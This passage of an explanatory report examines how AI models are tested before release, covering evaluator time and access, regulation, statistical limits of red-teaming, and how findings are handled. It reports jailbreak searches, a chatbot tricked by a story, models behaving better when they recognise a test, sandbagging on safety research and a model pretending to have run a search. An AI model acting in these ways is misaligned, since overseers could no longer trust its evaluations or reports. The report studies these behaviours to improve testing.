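| Leading US models (2026) | Days instead of weeks for some testers | Axios, July 2026 | None given |

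The figures in the table measure different things, so they don't show a steady decline. The six months for GPT-4 cover the whole project, while the week for GPT-4o covers one set of in-house tests. The 2025 figures from the Future of Life Institute are for the evaluator given the most time, so others may have had much less. xAI did not name its evaluators, which makes its figure hard to check.

Calendar time can also differ a lot from working time. Murgia interviewed GPT-4's testers and found that each had spent only 10 to 40 hours on the model, which a full-time evaluator could fit into a week. But the same hours are much more useful when spread over six months. Kahn could see the model's answers become safer because OpenAI had time to change it while she was still testing. A tester who gets the model a few days before launch may report a serious flaw but has little chance of checking the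 fix.

Several independent sources describe testing windows of about a week, and they include METR and Anthropic's documents as well as anonymous complaints. Short windows clearly happen at leading companies, but the evidence is too thin to say how common they are or whether the typical outside evaluator had less time in 2026 than in 2025.

### What limits a test besides time

Some evaluators lose testing time to limits on how much they can use the model. Google DeepMind and xAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside evaluators got higher limits than the public but still faced caps, such as a maximum number of requests per minute. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said it set no caps. Caps matter most when testing agents, because a single hacking task can take hundreds of requests. If an evaluator needs 500 runs and the cap allows 50 a day, the runs take ten days.

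Larger tests also use more computing power, and some evaluators told Axios that building good security benchmarks was becoming too expensive. Leading models now score highly on the routine ones, so evaluators need harder tasks. A developer or client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a version of a popular benchmark in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. One leading AI company told him that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would be cheaper, but the model would be probing systems whose owners had not agreed to take part.

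**Earlier checkpoints.** A former member of OpenAI's technical staff told the Financial Times that releasing a different model from the one evaluated was bad practice. OpenAI answered that its checkpoints were "basically identical" to what it launched. That may be true in most cases, but outside testers can't confirm it without testing the final version too. OpenAI gave GPT-5's assessors both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, according to the Future of Life Institute. xAI said it had released the same version of Grok 4 that went through the last round of safety tests.

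Giving testers more time doesn't ensure that they test the version that gets released, and can make it less likely. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change significantly over 20 business days, so an evaluator who starts early may write a thorough report on an outdated version. Starting early and repeating the key tests on the finished model would avoid this, but the developer would have to leave a few days between finishing the model and launching it.

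To produce a version that doesn't refuse, a developer usually has to remove both the filters around the model and the refusals trained into it. According to the Future of Life Institute, the deepest access Google DeepMind gave any outside evaluator to Gemini 2.5 Pro was to a version with the filters off but the refusal training still in place, so a refusal could still hide what the model knew. OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai each reported giving at least one evaluator a version without refusal training.

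A determined attacker might go further and fine-tune a model, which means retraining it on specialised data such as virology papers. OpenAI had committed to testing fine-tuned versions of its models, but the Financial Times found that it had done so only to a limited extent, with an older and less capable model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* notes that the safety report for o3-mini described a fine-tuned GPT-4o solving one biological task and gave no such result for newer models. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said that skipping these tests could lead companies to underestimate the worst risks. OpenAI said there was no agreed way to run fine-tuning tests and that it was confident in its methods.

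OpenAI later did this kind of test for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. The company says it fine-tuned the model to estimate the worst an attacker could achieve, then spent several weeks showing its methods and results to outside assessors. The assessors did not repeat the experiments because few organisations outside the big developers have the necessary computers and staff. OpenAI changed its procedure in response to their comments and published its reasons for rejecting other suggestions. This was a sensible use of the assessors' time, although it limited them to checking the company's experiment.

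Outside evaluators usually have what Charnock and colleagues call black-box access, meaning they can only send requests and read the replies. Grey-box access also gives them limited information from inside the model, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and lets them fine-tune it. White-box access lets them examine and alter all its internal workings. More access lets a tester learn more in a given time. The tester of the museum chatbot had to send her bedtime story fifty times to estimate how often it worked. An evaluator who can see the model's probabilities can estimate some such rates with far fewer attempts. By altering a model's internal workings, testers have also found dangerous abilities that they missed when they could only send requests.

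Developers have good reasons to hesitate to give evaluators more access. A model's output probabilities can reveal its size and design, and an evaluator who works for several companies might carry ideas from one to another. A helpful-only model would be useful to a criminal. Charnock and colleagues think developers could manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers and giving evaluators temporary accounts or inviting them on site, as companies in other industries do with auditors. They may be right, but they would not bear the loss if a model leaked. They would also reserve white-box access for cases such as a large jump in ability, and consider black-box access adequate for a minor update.

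Evaluators often know little about how the developer built the model or what its own staff have found. Suppose a model fails to answer a dangerous chemistry question. The cause might be a lack of knowledge, refusal training or an instruction in the system prompt, which is the text a developer gives the model before the user's first message. An evaluator who can read the system prompt can rule out one of these explanations in minutes. Internal test results would help even more, since they would show what the developer has already tested. Charnock and colleagues report that in one case OpenAI confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own. Many evaluators get less information than this, but METR still had to trust OpenAI's statement.

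OpenAI has published a fuller description of the access it grants than any other developer. By default, it gives outside assessors models that are ready for the public, with deeper access when a test requires it. For GPT-5, it supplied early checkpoints, some of its own results and versions with fewer safeguards. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering, which can reveal that it is deliberately underperforming. OpenAI also offers credits towards the cost of using its models. The list is substantial, but all the model access on it is black-box under Charnock and colleagues' definitions. OpenAI does not say how long assessors can expect to have.

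### What governments expect

The European Union has come closest to setting a standard. Companies that sign its code of practice for the most powerful general-purpose models agree to give both their own evaluators and outside ones enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of enough time for most risks and methods. Companies are also expected to give evaluators the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, relevant information such as the system prompt, enough computing power to repeat their tests and, where appropriate, access to the model's internals.

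By this standard, a week is far too short. GPT-5's longest window would also have fallen short, while Grok 4's would have passed and Gemini 2.5 Pro's might have. The comparison is slightly unfair because the code appeared in July 2025, too late to have shaped most of these tests. The code also gives 20 days as an example rather than a fixed minimum. A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches early and finds no qualified evaluator. If it finds none, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

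An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary US framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. A classified test determines which models qualify. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Unlike the EU's figure, which is a suggested minimum, the 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and stay within the limit. The order covers only the government's access, not access for private evaluators such as METR.

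According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order by its own terms creates no mandatory licensing. But within two weeks the Commerce Department had applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos, and the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this and other steps amount to a licensing system in practice. If so, the government has more power than any other tester to insist on enough time. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that the administration had also asked American developers not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, but dropped the request in October 2026.

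In the newest American commitments, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

### Why the windows shrink

Developers now release models more often. In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said that the company was training models much faster and that "release cycles have come down greatly in turn", which made it harder to coordinate safety work. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* quotes the remark in reporting the departure of Heidecke, who had defended the company's balance of speed and thoroughness a year earlier. Chen's admission was unusual for someone in charge of the schedule, though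 he was explaining a reorganisation and so had some reason to stress the difficulty.

A fixed testing period takes up more of a shorter product cycle. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on the June order, welcomed the cut from 90 days to 30 because 90 days "is more than an entire product cycle". On a 90-day cycle, the EU's 20 business days would take up almost a third of the time, not counting repairs and retesting. The developer also has to assign staff to supervise the evaluators. Competition adds to the pressure to shorten testing, and the Financial Times' sources blamed it for the short tests of o3.

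Testing also comes last, so if leaders fix a launch date and an earlier stage, such as training, runs late, testers have less time. This is roughly the situation the GPT-4o team prepared for with its dry runs. Faster releases also give the same small number of outside evaluators more models to test each year, so they may have to start on one model before they have finished writing up the last.

One response is to test earlier. Chen told Wired that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, went further, arguing in a post quoted by Axios that public release is no longer the important threshold. The Future of Life Institute reports that evaluators finished testing GPT-5 only after OpenAI had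 made it widely available to its own staff.

Another option is to fix the length of the test and let the launch date move. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that lawmakers set a minimum wait, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90, before a developer may use a much more capable model even internally. The developer would start the waiting period by sending an auditor a digital fingerprint of the exact version, which would also prevent a later swap. Training could continue during the wait, and the auditor could allow early use in an emergency. A legal minimum would bind competitors equally, so no company would fall behind by testing properly. It would also delay harmless models, unless regulators could tell in advance which ones were dangerous enough to need the wait. Anthropic voluntarily paused the general release of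 new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety work could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

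## What a limited test can and cannot show about risk

Testers with a week to examine a model can use it to look for flaws or to estimate how often the model will fail in public use. One success is enough to prove that a flaw exists, so a tester who gets the museum chatbot to leak an answer doesn't need statistics to confirm it. Estimating the failure rate is harder, and a tester who has found nothing still can't say that the risk is low.

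Methods that are good at finding flaws are often poor at measuring how common those flaws are. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that automated red-teaming steers towards prompts that make the model fail, so it reveals where and how a model fails but not how probable failure is. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) likewise notes that finding one input that causes a failure doesn't establish how often the failure occurs. The museum's tester knows that her bedtime story worked 18 times in 50, but she doesn't know how many visitors will tell the chatbot such a story.

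### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of some kind of request, and a tester sends it n such requests, each independent of the others. The chance that one request goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that all of them go well is (1 − p)^n. For an upper bound with 95% confidence, the tester looks for the failure rate at which a completely clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

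(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. If the public sent the model 10 million requests of the kind tested each day, it could fail 10,000 times a day. These numbers are illustrative, and the true rate might be zero, but 3,000 trials can't rule out a rate of 0.1%. To lower the upper bound to one failure a day, the tester would need 30 million clean trials.

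Medical researchers faced this problem long before AI developers did. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising drug trials, warns against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a trial recorded no side effects. It recommends using the rule of three and checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects and how long they followed the patients.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, can at best show that a model fails on fewer than about one request in 174. If the true failure rate were one in 1,000, the model would pass all 520 requests 59% of the time.

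Kaur still thinks such tests have some value. A model that failed on 1% of requests would have only a 0.5% chance of a clean run on AdvBench, so a clean run is good evidence against a failure rate that high. Rare failures are harder to rule out, especially when a wrong decision would do great harm. Kaur imagines a regulator who starts out undecided and considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This regulator would need 915 prompts without a failure to accept that a model's failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1%. If both rates were a hundred times lower, the regulator would need about 92,000. A benchmark can therefore give useful reassurance about common failures, but almost none about a catastrophic failure that happens once in a million requests.

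### When the trials don't count in full

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but test writers often produce many prompts by rewording a few templates. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so treating them as independent makes a clean result look stronger than it is. Kaur uses a standard approximate correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ measures how similarly the model responds to them. With 25 prompts per family and a ρ of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 3,000 prompts then count as about 880 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.34%.

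Human red-teaming fits the assumption even less well. If an expert sends a hundred messages and chooses each one based on the last reply, Kaur counts them all as one trial. A second trial would need a different person to start over without the first person's notes.

One trial of this kind can still provide strong evidence. Suppose an expert's attack would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the attack fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. In Kaur's example, a fixed list would need roughly 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a failure rate of one in 1,000. But if the attack also breaks 85% of acceptable models, its failure lowers the odds by only a third. To know which case applies, the evaluator has to try the attack on reference models, including one known to have the flaw. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such models,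 but that almost none publish how often the attack succeeds against them.

Developers often leave out simpler figures too. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 had given an answer worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. The share of harmful answers is closer to what users experience than the share of prompts that produced one. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading developers and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

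Even an accurately reported rate applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This difference matters less if the benchmarks resemble what attackers send, but nobody has published a large collection of real attacks to compare them with.

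### How long a search has to last

Because red-teamers search for flaws instead of working through a list, hours can be a better measure of their effort than trials. Suppose a flaw takes t expert hours to find on average, and every hour of searching has the same chance of revealing it. In a very short period d, the chance of missing the flaw is 1 − d/t. Multiplying the chances for all the short periods in T hours gives e^(−T/t), the chance of missing the flaw in the whole search, where e is about 2.718.

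Three testers working eight-hour days do 24 hours of testing a day. The table applies the formula to an easier flaw and a harder one.

| Search effort | Chance of missing a 40-hour flaw | Chance of missing a 400-hour flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Three testers for two days (48 hours) | 30% | 89% |
| Three testers for five days (120 hours) | 5% | 74% |
| Three testers for 20 days (480 hours) | Under 0.01% | 30% |
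| The public after release (10,000 hours) | Practically zero | Practically zero |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the average search time for a typical flaw, but they show why both sides of the argument about testing time can be right. Extending a test from two days to five greatly improves the chance of finding the easier flaw, which supports testers who ask for more time. But even the 20 business days that the EU's code suggests would leave a 30% chance of missing the harder one. The team would need 50 to reduce that to 5%, whereas a thousand users spending ten hours each would almost certainly find it. Developers are therefore right that some flaws will appear only in use, however careful the testers are.

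A short list of findings may omit most of a model's flaws. Under the same formula, if a model has ten unrelated 400-hour flaws, three testers working for five days have a 95% chance of finding at least one, but on average they will find between two and three. Fixing those would leave seven or eight for someone else to discover.

Real searches depart from these assumptions in several ways, some of which make the true risk higher:

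- **Attackers adapt.** They share what works, so a flaw that took one expert 400 hours may take the next person minutes. Testers also learn as they go, which makes their later hours more productive than their first.
- **Flaws cluster.** One finding often leads to several related ones, while a team that starts in the wrong place may miss the whole group. Three testers with similar training may also try the same ideas, in which case their 24 hours a day cover less ground than the formula assumes.
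- **The model changes.** Hours spent on an earlier checkpoint say nothing about a flaw that later training introduced.
- **The model may recognise the test.** If it behaves better when it does, extra hours of the same testing won't reveal how it behaves elsewhere.

### How long experts actually take

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives some of the few measurements of how long it takes to find a jailbreak. The institute's experts tested two leading models released six months apart, looking for a universal jailbreak that would get each model to help with biological misuse. On the first model, this took ten minutes, using a weakness that was already public. On the second, it took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

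Safeguards improved unevenly. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher, Davies (2025) reports that jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. AISI found almost no correlation between a model's score on a difficult science test and its resistance to attack, and concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work a company puts into them.

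If seven hours were the average, three testers would have only about a 3% chance of missing such a jailbreak in a single day. But one search is weak evidence of the average. Under the exponential model, a search that ended after seven hours is compatible with an average of anywhere from about two hours to more than 130. Repeating the search would narrow that range. However, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) reports that red-teaming takes so much labour that evaluators usually test each scenario only once.

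AISI's testers are unusually skilled, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer. It measured success by whether the model complied, which doesn't establish that the instructions were accurate or that a novice could follow them. The hours its testers needed are more useful for comparing safeguards than for predicting when a criminal will succeed.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

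Some researchers try to predict failures too rare for an ordinary test to catch. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, estimated the probability that a model would give a harmful answer to each question in a small test. This probability may be as low as one in a thousand. They then picked out the ten highest probabilities. On a suitable mathematical scale, the highest probabilities rise in a roughly straight line as the number of questions grows, so they could extend the line to estimate the highest probabilities in a much larger set.

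Jones and colleagues used 900 questions about making dangerous substances to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. That is a wide margin, but simply finding no harmful answers to the 900 questions would have given no forecast. To save time, they mostly measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which is a rough substitute for useful instructions. They also assumed that the larger set would contain the same kinds of question as the smaller one. A real attacker would change tactics after each refusal, and the researchers did not test how accurate the forecasts would be in that case.

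Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that a model that answers a question safely once may still answer it harmfully on another attempt. They asked several small open-weight models 313 harmful questions without attempting a jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions when each was asked once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when each was asked 10,000 times.

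Sending every question 10,000 times takes a lot of computing, so Angell and colleagues used a shortcut called importance sampling. They altered the model's internal workings to make harmful answers more common, collected answers from this version, and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to produce it. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators seldom get. An estimate for one wording of a question may also not hold for another, because an innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

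Eshra and colleagues avoid the need for such access by breaking a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, one in ten of those produces a very long answer, and one in ten of those an extreme one, the chance of an extreme answer is one in 1,000. The researchers can estimate each step from a modest sample, and they used as few as 200 queries to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced extremely long answers. The prompts came from an artificial source, and the researchers warn that the results can be used to compare models but not to predict how often users will see the behaviour.

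OpenAI's test came closer to real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) started with conversations that users had already had with an older model. The researchers removed the old model's last reply, had the new model write one, and counted how often it misbehaved. After the release, they compared this forecast with what happened. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

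Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a type of forbidden content became much more or less common, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The worst miss was for calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. This was 21 times as common in GPT-5.4 as forecast. For GPT-5.4 as a whole, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one.

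Williams and colleagues say their method doesn't solve the problem of catastrophic failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Old conversations also can't show what people will do with an ability the old model didn't have.

### When a model recognises the test

Statistical methods are of limited help if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. In the same study, researchers had GPT-5.2 read records of its own behaviour and classify each as a test or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Exam-style questions and requests for a particular file name often made the tests recognisable. The simulated conversations looked much more like real use, which is one of the method's main advantages.

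A model that can recognise a test when asked does not necessarily act on that recognition. In two groups of tests designed to tempt it to misbehave, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that someone was testing its conduct in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that measured how such reasoning affects behaviour. Working with OpenAI, Apollo edited the reasoning of o3, an older model. Removing thoughts about being tested raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting them lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. A test that o3 recognised would therefore have made the model look safer than it was.

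Evaluators can't always detect evaluation awareness by reading a model's reasoning. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of it in 6.5% of cases, although the model mentioned it in only 0.8%. Apollo concludes that evaluators should assume evaluation awareness is always present and should have access to models' internals. As an evaluator, Apollo would benefit from that access, but the o3 experiment shows a real effect that outsiders could not have measured from replies alone.

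Evaluators have found less evidence of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately hides its abilities. In 2025 AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests and found no model reasoning about sandbagging, though a few models noticed the test and acted differently. That result is less reassuring because OpenAI has since caught GPT-6 Astra holding back on safety research tasks.

### Other grounds for a risk bound

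A test that finds no problems can't rule out a rare catastrophe, so evaluators look for other reasons to believe that a risk is small. One approach is to add a safety margin. A developer that considers a model dangerous once it can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks might add safeguards at 30%, in case the model is more capable than the test suggests. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to build in margins for this kind of uncertainty.

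The main objection is that nobody knows how large the margin should be. According to the AI Security Institute, software that outsiders had built around existing models raised success on a programming benchmark by almost 40% in late 2024. The institute also reported in 2026 that letting agents use more computing power in a test changed how capable they appeared. A margin chosen before either effect was known might have been too small. Forecasting errors could provide a starting point, but OpenAI's worst miss would imply a margin of more than twentyfold for some behaviours, which would hold back many harmless models.

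Another approach is to show that the model lacks a dangerous ability even with its safeguards removed. If it can't help anyone make a weapon, it matters much less whether someone can jailbreak it. Labenz supported the release of GPT-4 for this reason, and AISI published a template in 2024 for making this argument about a model's hacking ability. The argument covers jailbreaks that nobody has found yet, which red-teaming can't do.

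The argument, however, depends on testers having brought out the best the model can do. In 2024 AISI said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a determined attacker could. The argument also weakens as models become more capable. AISI found that people without a scientific background were much more likely to write a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus with a leading model than with only the internet. A developer can try to limit what a model can do by removing dangerous material from its training data. AISI tested this on biological models in October 2026 and found it effective, but further training could sometimes bring the ability back.

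A written safety case combines several kinds of evidence. AISI defines it as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. A developer might argue, for example, that a jailbreak takes experts many hours, that its monitoring would detect most people attempting it in that time, and that it could block the jailbreak before the method spread. Each claim would need its own evidence, and a reviewer could challenge each separately. This is more informative than a statement that testers found nothing serious. AISI published a worked example for misuse safeguards in 2025.

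A safety case can still look stronger than the evidence behind it. If training and a filter each stop 99% of attacks, a developer might claim that only one attack in 10,000 gets past both. That is true only if the two fail independently, and AISI's universal jailbreaks got past whole systems of safeguards. Kaur suggests that a safety case should never express more confidence than its combined evidence can support, but doubts that anyone can apply this strictly when part of the evidence is expert judgement. Developers have to decide how much doubt to accept, and they usually write the safety cases for their own models.

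## What happens to a finding inside the company

A tester's finding has to reach someone with the power to decide before the developer can repair the flaw or knowingly accept it. Companies organise this differently, but the usual steps are a report, an attempt to reproduce the failure, a severity grade, assignment to an owner, a repair, a retest, and a decision to accept the remaining risk. Outsiders know about these steps mainly from interviews with testers and a few cases that an employee or a court made public.

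### Reporting, reproducing and grading

Some failures go unreported because the testers were looking for something else. In *Organization Matters*, a tester at a Chinese social media company describes how his four-person team checked a bot that writes comments under users' posts. They divided a list of keywords among themselves and each watched for their own share, so no one was responsible for catching a cruel comment that contained none of the keywords. An interviewee whom Singh and colleagues call Paras said that testers also tend to fall back on a list when they are free to look beyond it.

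The next step, reproducing the finding, is harder with a language model than with ordinary software because the model may answer differently each time. Suppose the tester of the museum chatbot reports that her bedtime story extracted the treasure-hunt answers in 18 of 50 attempts. At that rate, an engineer who tries it three times has about a 26% chance of getting three refusals, and may close the report as a mistake. With ten tries, the chance of getting only refusals falls to about 1%. Something like this may have happened to Nathan Labenz. OpenAI's staff said they couldn't reproduce his jailbreaks of GPT-4's "safety" version until he sent screenshots.

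People can also disagree about whether an attack worked. Practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* described replies that began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer. Many teams use a second AI model as a judge because they have too many replies to read, but one practitioner found that a judging program called StrongREJECT could score the same prompt differently between runs. A report that gives only the prompt and the verdict is therefore easy to dispute.

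A real finding can lose urgency when the company judges its severity. Paras said that "you cannot make a policy on one example" because colleagues push back. Staff look for similar failures and check whether these match a kind of harm the company already recognises. If not, someone has to define a new category, which he called an "excruciatingly long and drawn-out process". Whatever the company measures first also delays work on everything else. This caution helps avoid overreacting to a single odd reply, which may be a fluke, but it favours familiar harms over new ones.

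A low grade can be correct. One practitioner in the 2026 study pointed out that a model asked how to build a bomb may give fictional instructions that endanger nobody. Another said judging a recipe for poison gas requires a professional. None of the 22 people in the study reported working on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science, so some of them had to grade harms they weren't qualified to assess.

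### Finding an owner and making the repair

The person who understands a flaw may have no control over the product. Jasmine, another of Singh and colleagues' interviewees, trained models at a technology company. She could change a model's training data, but customers then adapted the model in ways she couldn't see. In her view, the people who know how to reduce harm are far removed from the people with the power to do it. The museum has a small version of this problem. The model's supplier could train it to decline bedtime stories, or the museum could take the answers out of the chatbot's instructions, so each can reasonably wait for the other to act.

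A reorganisation can also leave a finding without an owner. *Organization Matters* cites earlier research on how reorganisations broke up working relationships in AI ethics teams and erased institutional memory.

Cost affects which repair the owner chooses. An auditor told Singh and colleagues that red-team findings might contribute to fine-tuning but wouldn't justify retraining a large model from scratch, which costs millions of dollars. Another interviewee said the fix is often to change the software around the model instead of the model itself. That can be the better repair, as it would have been for the museum.

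The easiest fix blocks the reported example but not others of the same kind. David, an interviewee who had tested a model for a developer, recalled being told that the company might use his team's prompts to update its safety filters. If engineers block only those prompts, an attacker can reword them. The con-artist behaviour that Labenz kept reporting followed this pattern. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 refused the blunt request but complied with a subtler one.

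A fix can also overcorrect. Some developers counter stereotypes in generated images by adding words such as "female" or "Black" to a user's request for a doctor, without telling the user. One interviewee thought this reasonable, but Singh and colleagues note that the same strategy was central to the controversy over Google's Gemini, which produced images of multiracial Nazi-era German soldiers.

Better repairs address the cause of a failure. When researchers at Google DeepMind used one language model to attack another, they found that a single offensive joke appeared hundreds of times in the target's training data. They recommended deleting the joke before future training runs, though this would not fix the existing model.

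### Retesting and accepting what remains

When the museum's engineers retested their chatbot, the mouse story had almost stopped working, but a request for a crossword still got the answers fairly often. Anyone who retested only the mouse story would have closed the finding. A more reliable retest includes attacks that the repair team hasn't seen, along with ordinary questions to check that the model hasn't become less useful. Jasmine's team ran a full red-team exercise only for major releases, because running one for every small change would have been too expensive and slow. A company that works this way may ship a repair in a minor update with less thorough testing than the original model received.

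Nearly every fix leaves some risk, and somebody has to decide whether it is tolerable. A careful company records who accepted the risk and why. Otherwise the product can launch with the report still open, and the company takes on the risk without anyone deciding to accept it.

Testers often can't tell which of these happened. Singh and colleagues found that organisations rarely told outside consultants what they had done about a finding, and David never learned whether his finding had changed anything. Some companies accused of ignoring a report may therefore have fixed the flaw without telling the tester. But a tester who doesn't know about a fix can't point out that it solved only part of the problem.

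### Pressure on testers in China

*Organization Matters* provides the most detailed evidence of pressure on testers. For the paper, three researchers at Syracuse University interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. They recruited through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked the first participants to suggest others. Eight were in-house testers or engineers who also did testing, five were university researchers, two were testers at outsourcing firms, one was a product manager and one was an expert on crisis management. The interviews averaged 46 minutes and covered daily work, methods, relations with colleagues and stress.

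Eleven participants described testing that began after engineers had built the software, and four described testing just before public release. By then a serious finding means expensive rework and perhaps a late launch, so managers have a reason to hope the testers find little. One outsourced tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss "had already subtly hinted that we needed to let the blue team win". The blue team are the defenders, and letting them win would avoid trouble later. The same tester described a government project in which six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers. Another participant worked with a red team of four part-time interns.

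The other outsourced tester's team found a weakness that the defenders couldn't fix because it lay in the basic design of a weather-prediction system. The team broke into the system, paused the sensors linked to its AI, and generated fake disaster reports with some entertaining details. Managers at first thought the reports might attract attention on social media. Later they were furious and ordered the team to stop, even though finding such weaknesses was its job.

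An engineer at an online retailer said regulators were unlikely to single out her company because violations were common in the industry, and that being the safest would make the product worse for customers. The company therefore aimed to be "the second least" compliant. Under such a policy, a finding gets attention if it might make the company the worst in its industry. The company may leave a flaw alone because competitors have it too, even if everyone agrees that the flaw is real and harmful.

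Pressure on testers can be indirect. One participant said that testers who know how colleagues trained a model look for flaws where that training leads them, and become less creative. The crisis-management expert recalled a manager who told testers not to bother with attacks already published online, because engineers would have fixed them. That assumption is risky. A published jailbreak for the predecessor of DeepSeek's V4-Pro worked unchanged on V4-Pro.

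Most of the participants' companies offered no formal psychological support to people who spent their days looking at violent or sexual material. At the retailer, managers gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. Such treatment harms the testers and is a poor way to keep experienced staff.

The study is good evidence that such pressure exists but weak evidence of how common it is, particularly at the American companies that build most of the leading models. Its participants were 26 years old on average, more than half had under a year's experience of red-teaming, and only two were women. Much of the strongest testimony comes from the two outsourced testers, whose employers had clients to please, so it may not apply to in-house teams. The researchers heard mainly from testers, not from the managers whose behaviour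 the testers described. China's rules also shape the work. The crisis-management expert, for example, tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms that government agencies and monitoring firms had compiled.

### Where the interview studies agree

Singh and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners and participants in red-teaming events, and the interviews they quote are from 2023. They too heard that companies were better at finding flaws than at acting on them. One security specialist called red-teaming "kind of a waste of time" when developers have no process for using the results. The 2026 study included 22 practitioners in eight countries, but 15 were PhD students and only three came from industry, so it offers little evidence about pressure from managers. It does support the accounts of teams struggling with the earlier steps of reproducing a failure,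 judging it and fitting it into someone else's list of harms.

All three groups also distrusted automated testing or judging to some degree. In China, 11 participants had high hopes for automated red-teaming tools but didn't rely on the ones available. Most participants in the 2026 study trusted human judgement more than a model's, though they needed the model to handle the volume. These tools have improved quickly, so complaints about their quality may already be out of date, but the need to persuade colleagues that an automated finding matters is likely to last longer.

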